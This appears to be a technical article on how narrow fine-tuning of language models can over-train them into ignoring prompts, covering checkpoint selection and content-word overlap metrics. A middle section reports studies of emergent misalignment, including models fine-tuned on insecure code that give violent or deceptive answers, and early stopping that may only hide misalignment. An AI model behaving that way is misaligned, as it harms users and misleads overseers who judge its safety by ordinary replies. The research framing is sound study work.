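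An average doesn't show whether fine-tuning shifts the activations in the same direction on every prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured the shift prompt by prompt in 32-billion-parameter Qwen models fine-tuned on risky financial advice or insecure code, using both the training prompts and evaluation questions on other topics. They then tried to reconstruct the shift on each evaluation question from the average shift on the training prompts and the main directions in which the training shifts varied. With 128 directions, the reconstructed and actual shifts at the last token of the prompt had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 means they point the same way.

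Fine-tuning had therefore moved unrelated prompts in much the same directions as the training prompts. The similarity kept increasing as the researchers allowed more directions, up to the full 128, so the prompts had not all moved by the same vector. Prompts whose activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning also changed in more similar ways. At layer 32 of 64, this overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in similarity, against 3% for a comparison with random directions. At the last layer, it accounted for only 26%. In the toy model, $b$ would therefore need to be larger for prompts close to the training data than for distant ones. If the tea model's training data are all about food, the model may stop answering a question about breakfast well before it stops answering one about tyres.

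### Shortcuts and context

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) described a related failure in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*. They showed that fine-tuning a model on true but little-known facts can lead it to ignore whom or what a question is about. When asked for an obscure person's occupation, such a model may ignore the name and rely only on the type of question, answering "actor" because the word goes with questions about occupations.

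Their explanation uses a one-layer transformer, a simplified version of the standard design for language models. Its prediction combines what the weights associate with the name and with the type of question, and attention determines how much each counts. If the model has stored a fact only weakly, the name does little to predict the right answer during fine-tuning, so training shifts attention to the type of question. Training on well-known facts shifts attention back towards the name. The model can get a fact wrong while its weights still store it. A fact stored with strength $S$ comes out wrong only once attention to the name falls below $d/S$, for some constant $d$, so the model gets weakly stored facts wrong first.

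In experiments with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, fine-tuning on the better-known half of the facts beat fine-tuning on the lesser-known half by 7% on MMLU and by 4% and 6% on two other question sets. These modest differences in accuracy agree with the theory, but they don't measure how many wrong answers were generic.

Goyal and colleagues tracked a similar loss of the prompt's influence during training. They wrote passages that contradicted what a model already knew, such as a historical text implying that the capital of France is Lyon, and then asked the model about the contradicted fact. They measured context reliance, the share of answers that agreed with the passage, while fine-tuning Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three general instruction datasets. When Llama2-7B was trained on one of these, TULU, its context reliance rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%.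 Its average score on standard benchmarks improved throughout. On one of the tests, reliance peaked well before the end of the first epoch, so the decline did not require repeated examples.

Several explanations failed when the researchers tested them on Alpaca, another of the datasets. Reliance on the context still declined on questions about capitals after they removed the 5% of examples that mentioned countries or capitals. It also declined when they kept only the examples that came with a context, about 30% of the data. Reliance barely fell, however, when they removed the quarter of the data whose responses the model could predict best without the context.

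According to Goyal and colleagues, the examples that require the context have the highest loss early in training, so they dominate the gradient updates and the model learns to use the context. As their loss falls, examples whose answers the model already knows start to dominate. The model can reduce its loss on these further by relying on its own knowledge, so the updates push it to do that. The researchers proved that this reversal occurs in a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions. They also proved that a training step makes the subject of a question more predictive of its answer, so an example that initially required the context gradually stops requiring it. Training on a small dataset ten times would leave plenty of time for this to happen, though Goyal and colleagues did not test that case.

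These were broad fine-tunes, and the models still answered the question from memory after they stopped following the passage. In that respect the failure is milder than the tea model's, but it supports a more general argument that any part of the prompt can lose influence if the training responses are predictable without it. The initial rise does not occur in the toy model, where the prompt's influence only declines because the prompt doesn't help predict the response in any of the training examples.

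Adding examples with contradictory contexts, one for every ten examples in the Alpaca data, increased reliance on the context in similar tests but not in a test with altered quotations. Accuracy on SQuAD, an ordinary reading test, fell from 76% to 62%.

### Fine-tunes that kept following the prompt

Narrow training can also have the opposite effect. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two pretrained-only models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on one task at a time, then gave them general instructions. A language model judged their replies against those of a model trained on a broad set of instructions. A 50% win rate would mean equal quality.

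| Training task | Wins, Llama-2-7B | Wins, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on four of the five tasks made the models better at following unrelated instructions. Asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on maths problems talked about rivers and Native American tribes. Some habits from training remained. The recipe model began its answer with a hyphen, as all its training recipes did, and the maths model usually finished with the four hashes and a number that end every solution in its dataset. Both habits are constant shifts in the output, and neither stopped the model from answering the question.

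The chess models produced almost nothing but chess games. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because games begin in so few ways, often with "1. e4". Recipes also had a fixed beginning, a hyphen, but a model can still answer a question about state names after a hyphen, which it can hardly do after a chess move. The chess prompts also contained only the two players' ratings, which are little help in predicting their moves, so training gave the models little reason to use the prompt. The argument predicts that both features would weaken the prompt's influence, but one task out of five is not enough to tell which of them mattered.

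Another experiment in the same study fits the argument less well. Hewitt and colleagues trained both models on 1,030 good responses of many kinds and left every instruction blank. Nothing in this training rewarded using the prompt, yet the models won about 43% of comparisons with models trained on the same responses with their instructions. Pretraining seems to explain this. For about 80% of instructions, the pretrained-only Llama model already gave the correct response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction. Training made good responses in general more likely, and their relative probabilities from pretraining determined which one the model gave.

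Three handwritten rules that took no account of the instruction were enough to make a pretrained-only model follow instructions. The rules gradually raised the probability of ending the reply, penalised repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of its comparisons, ten times as many as without them. So a shift that is the same for every prompt is not harmful in itself. If it raises the probability of all good responses together, the prompt can still determine which one the model gives. The tea developer's shift favours one kind of response over all the others, so the prompt has less influence on the response.

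Hewitt and colleagues were not testing for over-training, and their method would have hidden much of it. They trained for 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 epochs and chose the number that gave the best replies on a separate set of general instructions, so they would have rejected any run length that destroyed instruction following. Their models also started without chat training, so the results may not carry over to a chat model that could already answer questions before fine-tuning.

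In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models on 2,000 short passages of fiction for 20 epochs, far longer than most developers would, until the training loss was close to zero. They called the result hyperfitting. They then gave each model the first 32 tokens of a text and had it continue using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and tends to make ordinary models repeat themselves.

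Human judges rated the models' writing more highly after hyperfitting. They judged the longer continuations from the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 equal to or better than the original text in 25.6% of cases before hyperfitting and 42.9% afterwards. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figure rose from 34.4% to 52.4%. The improvement extended to encyclopedia articles and news, although the models had trained only on fiction. Fewer than 2% of the generated texts shared a passage of more than ten tokens with the training data, and blocking such passages made no noticeable difference to quality.

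The models became far more certain, but their continuations remained varied. The average probability of Llama's most likely next token rose from 48% to 74%, even though it predicted held-out text much worse than before. Measured by shared word sequences, its continuations were about as different from one another as before. Greedy decoding involves no randomness, so two continuations can differ only if their openings do. The openings must therefore still have strongly affected the text.

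Given this result, a very low training loss is not enough to conclude that a model ignores its prompt. The result is still consistent with the four premises, because 2,000 random passages of fiction share no single behaviour, so training on them could not lower the loss much by favouring one kind of text. The researchers also used a very low learning rate, one millionth, to preserve what the models already knew. And continuing a story well is a looser test than answering a question, since judges can like a passage that wanders from its opening. Under the argument, damage should be greatest when a developer combines interchangeable responses with long training, and only the chess fine-tunes come close to that among these runs.

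## Under-training, over-training and the range between them

Two measurements at each checkpoint can show whether a narrow fine-tune has had too little training or too much. One is $A(t)$, the share of replies that show the trained behaviour after $t$ steps. The other is prompt dependence relative to the base model,

$$G(t) = \frac{I_t(X;Y)}{I_0(X;Y)},$$

where $I_t$ is the mutual information between prompts and replies at step $t$ and $I_0$ is its value before fine-tuning. Both should come from prompts outside the training data.

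During training, $A$ rises from near zero, while $G$ starts at 1 and may fall. The developer chooses the lowest acceptable value of each, $a$ and $g$. $A$ first reaches $a$ at step $t_A$, and $G$ first drops below $g$ at step $t_G$. The model is under-trained before $t_A$ and over-trained from $t_G$ onwards. If $t_A$ comes first, the usable range runs from $t_A$ to just before $t_G$. If $t_G$ comes first, no checkpoint is acceptable, because the model stops answering before it has reliably learned the behaviour.

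Dierking and colleagues' models, trained on cultural values, followed this pattern for a single instruction. They learned the preference well before they stopped obeying requests to take the other side.

Das (2026), in *TIME*, found a usable range when fine-tuning Qwen3 models to reason in short bursts wherever a conversation calls for it. The last stage of training used 128 varied conversations in a single batch, so each epoch was one step. If training stopped too early, the models had not reliably learned when to reason. If it went on too long, they increasingly fell into infinite loops, misplaced their reasoning markers and lost their style, especially as the loss approached 1.0. Das therefore kept the earliest checkpoint with a loss between 1.045 and 1.050.

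| Model size | Step of the chosen checkpoint | Last step of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 18 | 35 |
| 14 billion | 24 | 36 |
| 8 billion | 30 | 40 |
| 4 billion | 31 | 46 |

The larger models reached that point in fewer steps, so a step count that suits a small model may over-train a large one. The margin was also narrow, since a loss of 1.05 per token corresponds to a typical probability of 35% for the correct token, and a loss of 1.0 to 37%. However, the late failures were mostly broken output rather than fluent replies to the wrong question, so Das's second curve is not quite $G$.

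### When the range exists

A behaviour that adds to the answer, such as a closing sentence about tea, need not lower $G$, so the usable range can be very long. There is no usable range if the behaviour replaces the answer. A model that gives the same stock reply in a share $q$ of cases, and otherwise replies as before, has $A = q$ and $G = 1 - q$, provided the stock reply is not also a real answer to one of the prompts. Raising $A$ to 0.95 then lowers $G$ to 0.05.

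Most behaviours fall between these cases, and high average rates of showing the behaviour and answering the prompt do not guarantee that the same replies do both. If 95% of replies mention tea and 90% answer the question, between 85% ($0.95 + 0.90 - 1$) and 90% do both. An average can also hide a group of prompts for which training has already passed the end of the range, such as questions about breakfast for the tea model.

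Fine-tuning sometimes teaches a model an unintended feature, such as brevity, that displaces the answer. *InstructReplay* (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on 9,600 factual questions with short answers, then tested them on IFEval, a set of prompts whose instructions a program can check. One prompt asked for a letter to a friend, all in lower case, urging them to vote. The fine-tuned SmolLM3 wrote a single sentence and ignored the lower-case instruction. Across 60 fine-tuned models, those whose replies had shortened most relative to the original model tended to lose the most accuracy on IFEval, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Choosing a better point to stop training would not be enough to resolve this conflict, because a model cannot keep every reply to one sentence and also write letters on request.

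The first curve can also level off too low. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B over three epochs of supervised fine-tuning on various kinds of misaligned responses. The average rate of misaligned answers on the paper's narrow tests was 31.9% after one epoch, 33.0% after two and 33.5% after three. A developer who needed the behaviour in half of all replies would gain almost nothing from more epochs, but would still risk losing prompt dependence.

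### How learning rate, steps and data move it

When the steps are very small, the change in the toy model of the tea phrase depends only on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so halving the rate doubles both $t_A$ and $t_G$. If the usable range runs from step 12 to step 22, a developer who saves a checkpoint every 25 steps will miss it. At half the learning rate, the range runs from step 24 to step 44 and includes the checkpoint at step 25. But if $t_G$ comes before $t_A$, a lower rate only delays the failure.

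A coarse search over other settings can miss the range in the same way. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) compared reply length, the trained behaviour, with the replies' narrative and grammatical coherence. Widely spaced training settings mostly produced models near one extreme or the other, while a search concentrated around the bend in the trade-off curve found models in between.

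High learning rates can damage a model in ways that a shorter run would not fix. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained Qwen3 and Llama models on four datasets from business customers. A LoRA learning rate of 0.001 was close to the best for every model size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. At 0.003, 38 runs failed to beat the untuned model's loss on held-out examples, and the larger models were generally less stable.

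The learning-rate schedule matters too. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on customer-support data for eight epochs, once with a decaying learning rate and once with a constant one. Held-out loss was almost the same, 0.14 with the decaying rate and 0.13 with the constant one, but the first model scored 39% on IFEval and the second 15%. Although this is only one pair of runs, it suggests that instruction-following can change a lot while held-out loss barely changes.

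At a fixed batch size, a longer run either repeats examples or adds new ones, and the two have different effects. O'Neill and colleagues compared runs of one, two, four and eight epochs on 5,000 examples. IFEval scores fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations of model, method and dataset, and the steepest drops were on instruction-heavy tasks. Qwen3-8B scored 78% before tuning, 73% after two epochs of full fine-tuning on the support data, and 34% after eight. Using LoRA did not protect against such declines. IFEval measures only part of prompt dependence, since a model can break a formatting rule and still answer the question.

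In further runs with 10,000 and 15,000 examples, new examples lowered the held-out loss more than extra passes through the old ones. The best number of epochs stayed at about two, and going from one epoch to four reduced IFEval scores in 10 of 12 comparisons. A developer whose model needs more training should therefore look for new examples first. But another thousand interchangeable speeches about Assam would do no more to train the model to use the prompt than the first sixty did.

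Too few repetitions can also leave a model under-trained. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on long worked solutions. Even with 51,200 different examples, models that saw each one once did not reliably end their replies. Models that trained for 16 epochs memorised their examples almost perfectly, whether there were 200 or 3,200 of them. So no single number of epochs is safe for every task.

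### Misalignment after the task is learned

Schreiber and Goldstein made the most detailed study of the timing of a side effect. They measured emergent misalignment, not whether models still answered the question. A misaligned reply can be a complete answer to its prompt, so their results support the two-curve account only by analogy.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code. For the open models, they used LoRA with rank 32 and $\alpha = 64$ on all the attention and feed-forward layers. One epoch of 5,400 examples in batches of 128 took 43 steps. Because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment, they also trained a control version of each model on secure code.

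The alignment test consisted of 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. The secure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the betrayal sentence with "end the friendship", while the insecure version wrote that it would track the person down with a gun. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a run as misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly lower than the secure one. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this criterion on both random seeds and three other models met it on one, for a total of seven misaligned runs.

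For each of these runs, they worked backwards from the end to the latest checkpoint at which the two versions did not differ significantly. They then calculated how much of the task the model had learned by that step:

$$\text{task progress} = \frac{C_0 - C_t}{C_0 - C_{\text{final}}},$$

where $C$ is a score for the security of the model's code, which falls as it learns to write insecure code.

| Model and seed | Task progress | Last safe step | Examples seen by then |
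|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 75.1% | 12 | 1,536 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 87.2% | 28 | 3,584 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 93.3% | 8 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 96.6% | 24 | 3,072 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 98.5% | 36 | 4,608 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 100% | 8 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 100% | 32 | 4,096 |

On average, the models had done 93% of their task learning by the last safe step. DeepSeek-V3.1 had seen only 1,024 of the 5,400 examples by then, so most of its run added misalignment but little task learning. Stopping at the last safe step gave up more task learning in two cases, a quarter for one Qwen3-235B run and an eighth for Llama-3.1-70B.

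These safe steps are probably somewhat optimistic, because a difference that is not significant may still be real, and searching backwards through noisy scores favours a late checkpoint that happened to do well. The timing is also uncertain by a few steps, because the stated method saves a checkpoint every five steps, but all seven safe steps are multiples of four.

Thirteen runs got significantly worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In 11 of them, stopping early avoided the decline and kept 99% of task progress on average. The other two had no usable range. At the last safe checkpoint, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had made 5.9% of its task progress and Llama-3.1-70B had made none. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that these models learned something general, such as being deceptive, and wrote insecure code as a special case of it.

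OpenAI's service gave them only the final GPT-4o model, so they could not choose among intermediate checkpoints. They tried to create some by training on successive slices of the data, but small slices had no measurable effect and large ones skipped over the transition. Instead, they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the gap between the insecure and secure versions shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56. They tried only one reduced rate, so it is unclear whether another could have removed the gap entirely.

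The pattern was much weaker in a repeat of the study with reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and the 11 that had a safe checkpoint reached it at step 4 or earlier. By then, the training loss had made only 38.6% of its total improvement on average, and no model had reached 90%. One likely reason is that the alignment test included questions about harm and safety, so it partly measured the trained behaviour. The tea developer would face a similar problem if the training responses contained nothing but praise of tea, because learning to praise tea would be almost the same change as ceasing to answer the prompt.

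Truthfulness was again easier to preserve. It declined in seven of the medical models, and four of these had a safe checkpoint after at least 90% of the improvement in loss. Schreiber and Goldstein report this as 67%, but they leave out one model that had no safe checkpoint. Including it gives 57%.

A model that passes the test at an early checkpoint may still have changed more than is visible in its ordinary replies. When a hostile system prompt encouraged bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the secure-code version. Under a prompt that told it to be evil, however, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 was closer to its secure-code version than to its fully trained one. Stopping early therefore seems to have prevented most of the change in DeepSeek-V3.1 but only hidden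 it in Qwen3-235B.

Other work gives mixed support for a gap between learning the task and becoming misaligned. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) constrained selected internal features to prevent misalignment. This worked well for one epoch, but misalignment eventually returned with further training. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. Misalignment usually increased steadily as the training loss fell, and no schedule produced a meaningfully better aligned model at the same or a lower loss. For that dataset, a developer may have to give up some of the trained behaviour to avoid the side effect. Financial advice may also be closer to the test questions than code is, as medical advice was.

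### Why the loss can miss over-training

Developers often watch the validation loss, the average loss on examples held out of training. If those examples come from the same narrow set as the training data, the validation loss can't show that the model has stopped answering the prompt. For example, if the tea developer holds out ten interchangeable speeches about Assam, the validation loss, like the training loss, can keep falling while $G$ drops to zero.

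The problem is smaller when the held-out responses do answer their questions, but it remains. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, and only the first five are hard to predict without the prompt. Further training might raise the loss on each of those five tokens by 2, which adds 10 to the total, while better house style lowers the loss on each of the other 95 by 0.15, which subtracts 14.25. The average loss improves even though the model has become much worse at starting the right answer. In use, the model has to continue from its own opening instead of the correct one, so it may never get back to the question. A held-out set about drinks also doesn't measure how the model answers questions about tyres.

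Accuracy can also fail to reveal damage from fine-tuning. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four models that normally write out their reasoning before answering. The training data were chemistry questions with explanations and answers but no separate reasoning. Testing every 100 steps, they found several settings in which the models answered well when they reasoned, but reasoned much less often. A developer who checked only the final answers could have missed the change. Losing the reasoning is different from ignoring the question, but in both cases the training data did nothing to preserve the behaviour that was lost.

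Validation loss can also give a false alarm. In O'Neill and colleagues' runs with 5,000 examples, it was lowest at about two epochs and then rose in every case, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. Yet an automatic judge's scores for the models' work on those tasks held steady or improved through all eight epochs. One explanation is that the loss penalises certainty about wording. If a model gives a probability of 0.01 to one of two equally good phrases, it incurs a loss of 4.6 when the held-out response uses that phrase.

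### Choosing a checkpoint

In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) tested how well validation loss picks a checkpoint, using 75 completed runs on mathematics and commonsense questions with checkpoints every 25 steps. The best and worst checkpoints in a run typically differed by 3.5 percentage points in accuracy. On separate test questions, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was 0.76 points less accurate than the last checkpoint (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.32).

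They also tried two rules based on each checkpoint's generated answers. One chose the checkpoint with the most correct answers to the validation questions. The other chose the checkpoint that agreed most often with the majority of checkpoints, which required no answer key. In 60 mathematics runs, these rules beat validation loss by 0.71 and 0.85 points. Neither was clearly better than keeping the last checkpoint, with gains of 0.01 and 0.15 points and intervals that included zero. Twelve new runs on commonsense questions showed the same pattern.

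This doesn't justify keeping the last checkpoint of a narrow fine-tune, which may ignore its prompt. A model needs the question to get a maths problem right, so the scores would have collapsed if the last checkpoints had been ignoring their prompts. Generated answers were a better guide than the loss, even on tasks where the loss could reasonably have been expected to work, and that finding does carry over to narrow fine-tunes.

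A checkpoint chosen on one set of prompts needs to be judged on a second set. When Chang and colleagues picked the most accurate checkpoint on half of the test questions, it beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other. The safe checkpoints in the insecure-code study may likewise look safer than they are, because Schreiber and Goldstein used the same 240 sentences to find them and to declare them safe.

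Validation loss is more useful for choosing other settings. O'Neill and colleagues compared 224 one-epoch runs with different learning rates and batch sizes. For a given model, dataset and training method, runs with lower validation loss usually did better on the task, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. This pattern did not hold across model families. Llama models could have a lower loss than similarly sized Qwen models and still score worse. A developer can reasonably use validation loss to choose a learning rate, then measure $A$ and $G$ from generated replies to decide when to stop.

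### Catastrophic overtraining

The similar term "catastrophic overtraining" refers to pretraining rather than fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) uses it for pretraining that continues past the point where more of it makes a model worse after later changes, such as fine-tuning. The researchers took copies of OLMo-1B from different stages of pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also did about 2% worse on standard benchmarks, although it had been the better model before fine-tuning. The researchers did not see this decline in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

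Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. They pretrained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise did more damage to the models with more pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect, and at higher rates, performance began to decline after less pretraining.

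A heavily pretrained model might therefore have an earlier $t_G$ in a narrow fine-tune, because each step would do more damage. But Springer and colleagues measured benchmark scores and how well the models predicted text, not whether replies still depended on the prompt.

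## Measuring content-word overlap

Calculating $G$ exactly would require the probability of every possible reply to every prompt. A developer can use content-word overlap as a rough substitute, which is the share of the prompt's meaning-bearing words that reappear in the reply. A useful reply to a question about a flat bicycle tyre will probably contain "tyre" or "bicycle", while a speech about Assam will probably contain neither.

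### The procedure

For each prompt $x$ and reply $y$:

1. Split both texts into words and drop the punctuation.
2. Put every word in lower case.
3. Remove function words, such as "how", "the" and "of", using a fixed list.
4. Reduce the remaining words to a common form, so that "tyres" becomes "tyre" and "fixing" becomes "fix".
5. Collect the results into two sets, $C(x)$ for the prompt and $C(y)$ for the reply, and compute

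$$O(x,y) = \frac{|C(x) \cap C(y)|}{|C(x)|}.$$

The score is 0 if none of the prompt's content words appear in the response and 1 if all of them do. Averaging the score over many prompts gives one number per checkpoint. Because $C(x)$ and $C(y)$ are sets, a word counts once however often it appears. The score is undefined for a prompt that contains only function words, such as "How are you?"

In *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, Broder calls this kind of fraction the containment of one document in another. His definition also covers sequences of several words. He was looking for near-duplicate web pages, and his method, too, starts by ignoring punctuation, formatting and capitalization.

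The third step is necessary because function words appear in almost any English text. "How do I fix a flat bicycle tyre?" has eight words, including "a", which also appears in the over-trained model's speech about tea. If the developer kept the function words, the speech would score 1/8 for "a" alone.

The fourth step can use either a stemmer, which cuts off word endings by rule, or a lemmatiser, which looks up the dictionary form. Stemmers are simpler but can merge unrelated words. The widely used Porter stemmer, for example, turns both "university" and "universe" into "univers". Neither tool is likely to match "tyre" with the American "tire", so the developer should convert all the texts to one spelling first. The developer must also use the same word list and tools for every checkpoint, or the scores will not be comparable.

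### Scores for the tea model

The prompt "How do I fix a flat bicycle tyre?" has four content words: fix, flat, bicycle and tyre. Removing the words on an ordinary list of function words leaves these content words in the three invented replies.

| State of the model | Content words in the reply |
|---|---|
| Under-trained | **fix**, **flat**, take, wheel, **bicycle**, lever, **tyre**, rim, patch, hole, inner, tube, pump |
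| As intended | **fix**, **flat**, lever, **tyre**, rim, patch, hole, inner, tube, put, kettle, glue, dry, cup, tea, make, wait, pleasant |
| Over-trained | thing, comfort, good, cup, tea, warm, pot, first, choose, strong, assam, let, steep, four, minute |

Two other measures also compare the words of the prompt and the reply. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two texts together:

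$$J(x,y) = \frac{|C(x) \cap C(y)|}{|C(x) \cup C(y)|}.$$

Broder calls this measure resemblance, and *Finding near-duplicate documents*, a set of Princeton University course notes, identifies it as the Jaccard coefficient. The other measure uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that appear in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Dividing its length by the number of words in the reply gives a score between 0 and 1. The LCS scores below include function words.

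| State of the model | Words in reply | Content-word overlap | Jaccard similarity | LCS ÷ reply length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-trained | 28 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/13 = 0.31 | 4/28 = 0.14 |
| As intended | 34 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/19 = 0.16 | 3/34 = 0.09 |
| Over-trained | 26 | 0/4 = 0.00 | 0/19 = 0.00 | 1/26 = 0.04 |

All three measures rank the replies in the same order, but content-word overlap separates the over-trained reply from the others most clearly. The intended reply scores 0.75 because it omits the word "bicycle", but the advice is just as good without it, so a score below 1 does not by itself indicate a fault.

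### How reply length affects the scores

Suppose the intended reply continued for another 100 words about testing the repair, adding 50 new content words, none of them from the prompt. Its content-word overlap would still be 0.75, but its Jaccard similarity would drop from 0.16 to 3/69, or 0.04, and its LCS score from 0.09 to 3/134, or 0.02. The speech about tea has an LCS score of 0.04, so it would rank above a thorough answer to the question on that measure.

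Content-word overlap has the opposite bias, since adding words to a reply can raise the score but never lower it. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026), a comparison of texts by 13 models, notes that vocabulary grows as answers get longer. A larger vocabulary makes accidental matches more likely. If a word makes up a share $f$ of ordinary text and appears independently of its neighbours, the chance of finding it at least once in $n$ words is

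$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

For a common word with $f = 0.002$, this is 5% in a 26-word reply and 55% in a 400-word reply. A model that ignores its prompts can therefore score fairly well if its replies are long and the prompts contain common words like "good" and "time". The shuffled-prompt control measures how much of the score comes from these chance matches.

Shorter replies can cause a false alarm because they have less room for the prompt's words, even if they answer the question. The fine-tuned models in *InstructReplay* often gave much shorter replies after training. Cutting all replies to the same number of words before counting reduces this problem, but it can cut off an answer that follows a long preamble.

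### Choosing the prompts

Each prompt should have several content words. With only two, a reply can only score 0, 0.5 or 1, and replacing one of them with a synonym lowers the score by 0.5.

Evidence on prompt length comes from work on student essays. Louis and Higgins, in *Off-topic essay detection using short prompt texts*, compared the content words of essays with those of their prompts, giving more weight to rarer words. They counted an essay as on topic if it was more similar to its own prompt than to nine others. Their off-topic examples were essays written for one prompt and tested against another.

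| Writers | Average content words in prompt | On-topic essays wrongly flagged | Off-topic essays missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 60 | 0.20% | 6.20% |
| Advanced | 13 | 2.94% | 8.90% |
| Learners of English | 276 | 0.73% | 11.79% |
| Learners of English | 9 | 9.73% | 11.07% |

In both groups of writers, false alarms were more than ten times as common with the shorter prompts. The tasks also differed, so prompt length may not account for the whole gap. Chat replies are often shorter than essays and offer fewer chances for a match, so even 9 content words may not be enough to judge a single reply. Averaging over prompts makes the measure more reliable. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 0.03.

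The prompts should cover many subjects. If they were all about bicycles, a model that made the same general remarks about cycling every time would score well. The prompts should also not appear in the training data, which the model may have memorised.

Prompts about the trained behaviour can't show whether the model is ignoring the prompt. Suppose the developer asks the over-trained model, "How do I choose a good strong tea?" The stock speech contains all four content words (choose, good, strong and tea), so it scores 1.00, even though the model would have said the same thing in reply to a question about tyres. Questions on neighbouring subjects, such as breakfast, are still worth asking, but the developer should average their scores separately.

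Words that describe the task can also lower the score of a good response. "Write a short poem about autumn rain" has five content words, but a good poem might contain only "autumn" and "rain", for a score of 0.40. The developer can add words like "write", "short" and "poem" to the list of words to remove, or choose questions whose content words mostly name the subject.

### Overlap before and after fine-tuning

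In *The Oracle Has Spoken*, a study of how models learn to hold a conversation, Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025) measured how much responses overlapped with the prompt before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned pretrained-only Pythia models of five sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for ten epochs on 10,000 conversations from each of three collections. Their overlap score was the LCS of all tokens divided by the length of the response. They also computed it for the reference responses in each collection.

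| Collection | Model size | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Reference responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 160 million | 0.0104 | 0.1424 | 0.1526 |
| Dolly | 6.9 billion | 0.0189 | 0.1689 | 0.1526 |
| ShareGPT | 160 million | 0.0182 | 0.0450 | 0.0640 |
| ShareGPT | 6.9 billion | 0.0307 | 0.0557 | 0.0640 |

Overlap rose in all 15 combinations of model and collection, by a factor of 1.8 to 14. A model with no chat training also scores low, so over-training isn't the only cause of low overlap. Over-training a narrow fine-tune could still reduce overlap, because these models started out unable to hold a conversation and trained on thousands of varied ones, while the tea developer starts with a working chat model and trains it on a single theme.

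Part of the increase may be due to length. A prompt of ten tokens cannot score above 0.02 against a response of 500, so the score would rise if the models just learned to write shorter responses. Chen and colleagues also measured diversity, the number of different words divided by the length of the response. On Dolly, this rose from 0.25 to 0.51 for the smallest model. They attribute the low initial figure to repetition, but the ratio also tends to be lower in longer texts, so its rise doesn't rule out an effect of length.

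After fine-tuning, overlap was higher than in the reference responses in 8 of the 15 combinations, so a higher score is not always better. A score near the reference also doesn't show that a model answers well. On Dolly, the smallest model came close to the reference overlap, but GPT-4 rated its recognition of the user's intent at 1.5 out of 10, compared with 7.7 for the largest model. Overlap and diversity together accounted for 22% of the variation in these ratings.

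The older chatbots in *Deep Learning Based Chatbot Models* (2019) also gave poor replies when they had trained too little. Their responses were usually very generic before they overfitted, and more varied after they had overfitted slightly. A reply like "I don't know" contains nothing from the user's question, whether the model has trained too little or too much, so a developer needs overlap scores from several checkpoints, starting with the base model, to tell the two cases apart.

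### Good answers with low scores

Paraphrase is the most obvious cause of false alarms. Suppose the model replies, "Take the wheel off your bike, prise the tire loose and glue a patch over the puncture." This is sound advice, but it contains none of the words "fix", "flat", "bicycle" and "tyre", so without spelling conversion it scores 0, the same as the speech about tea.

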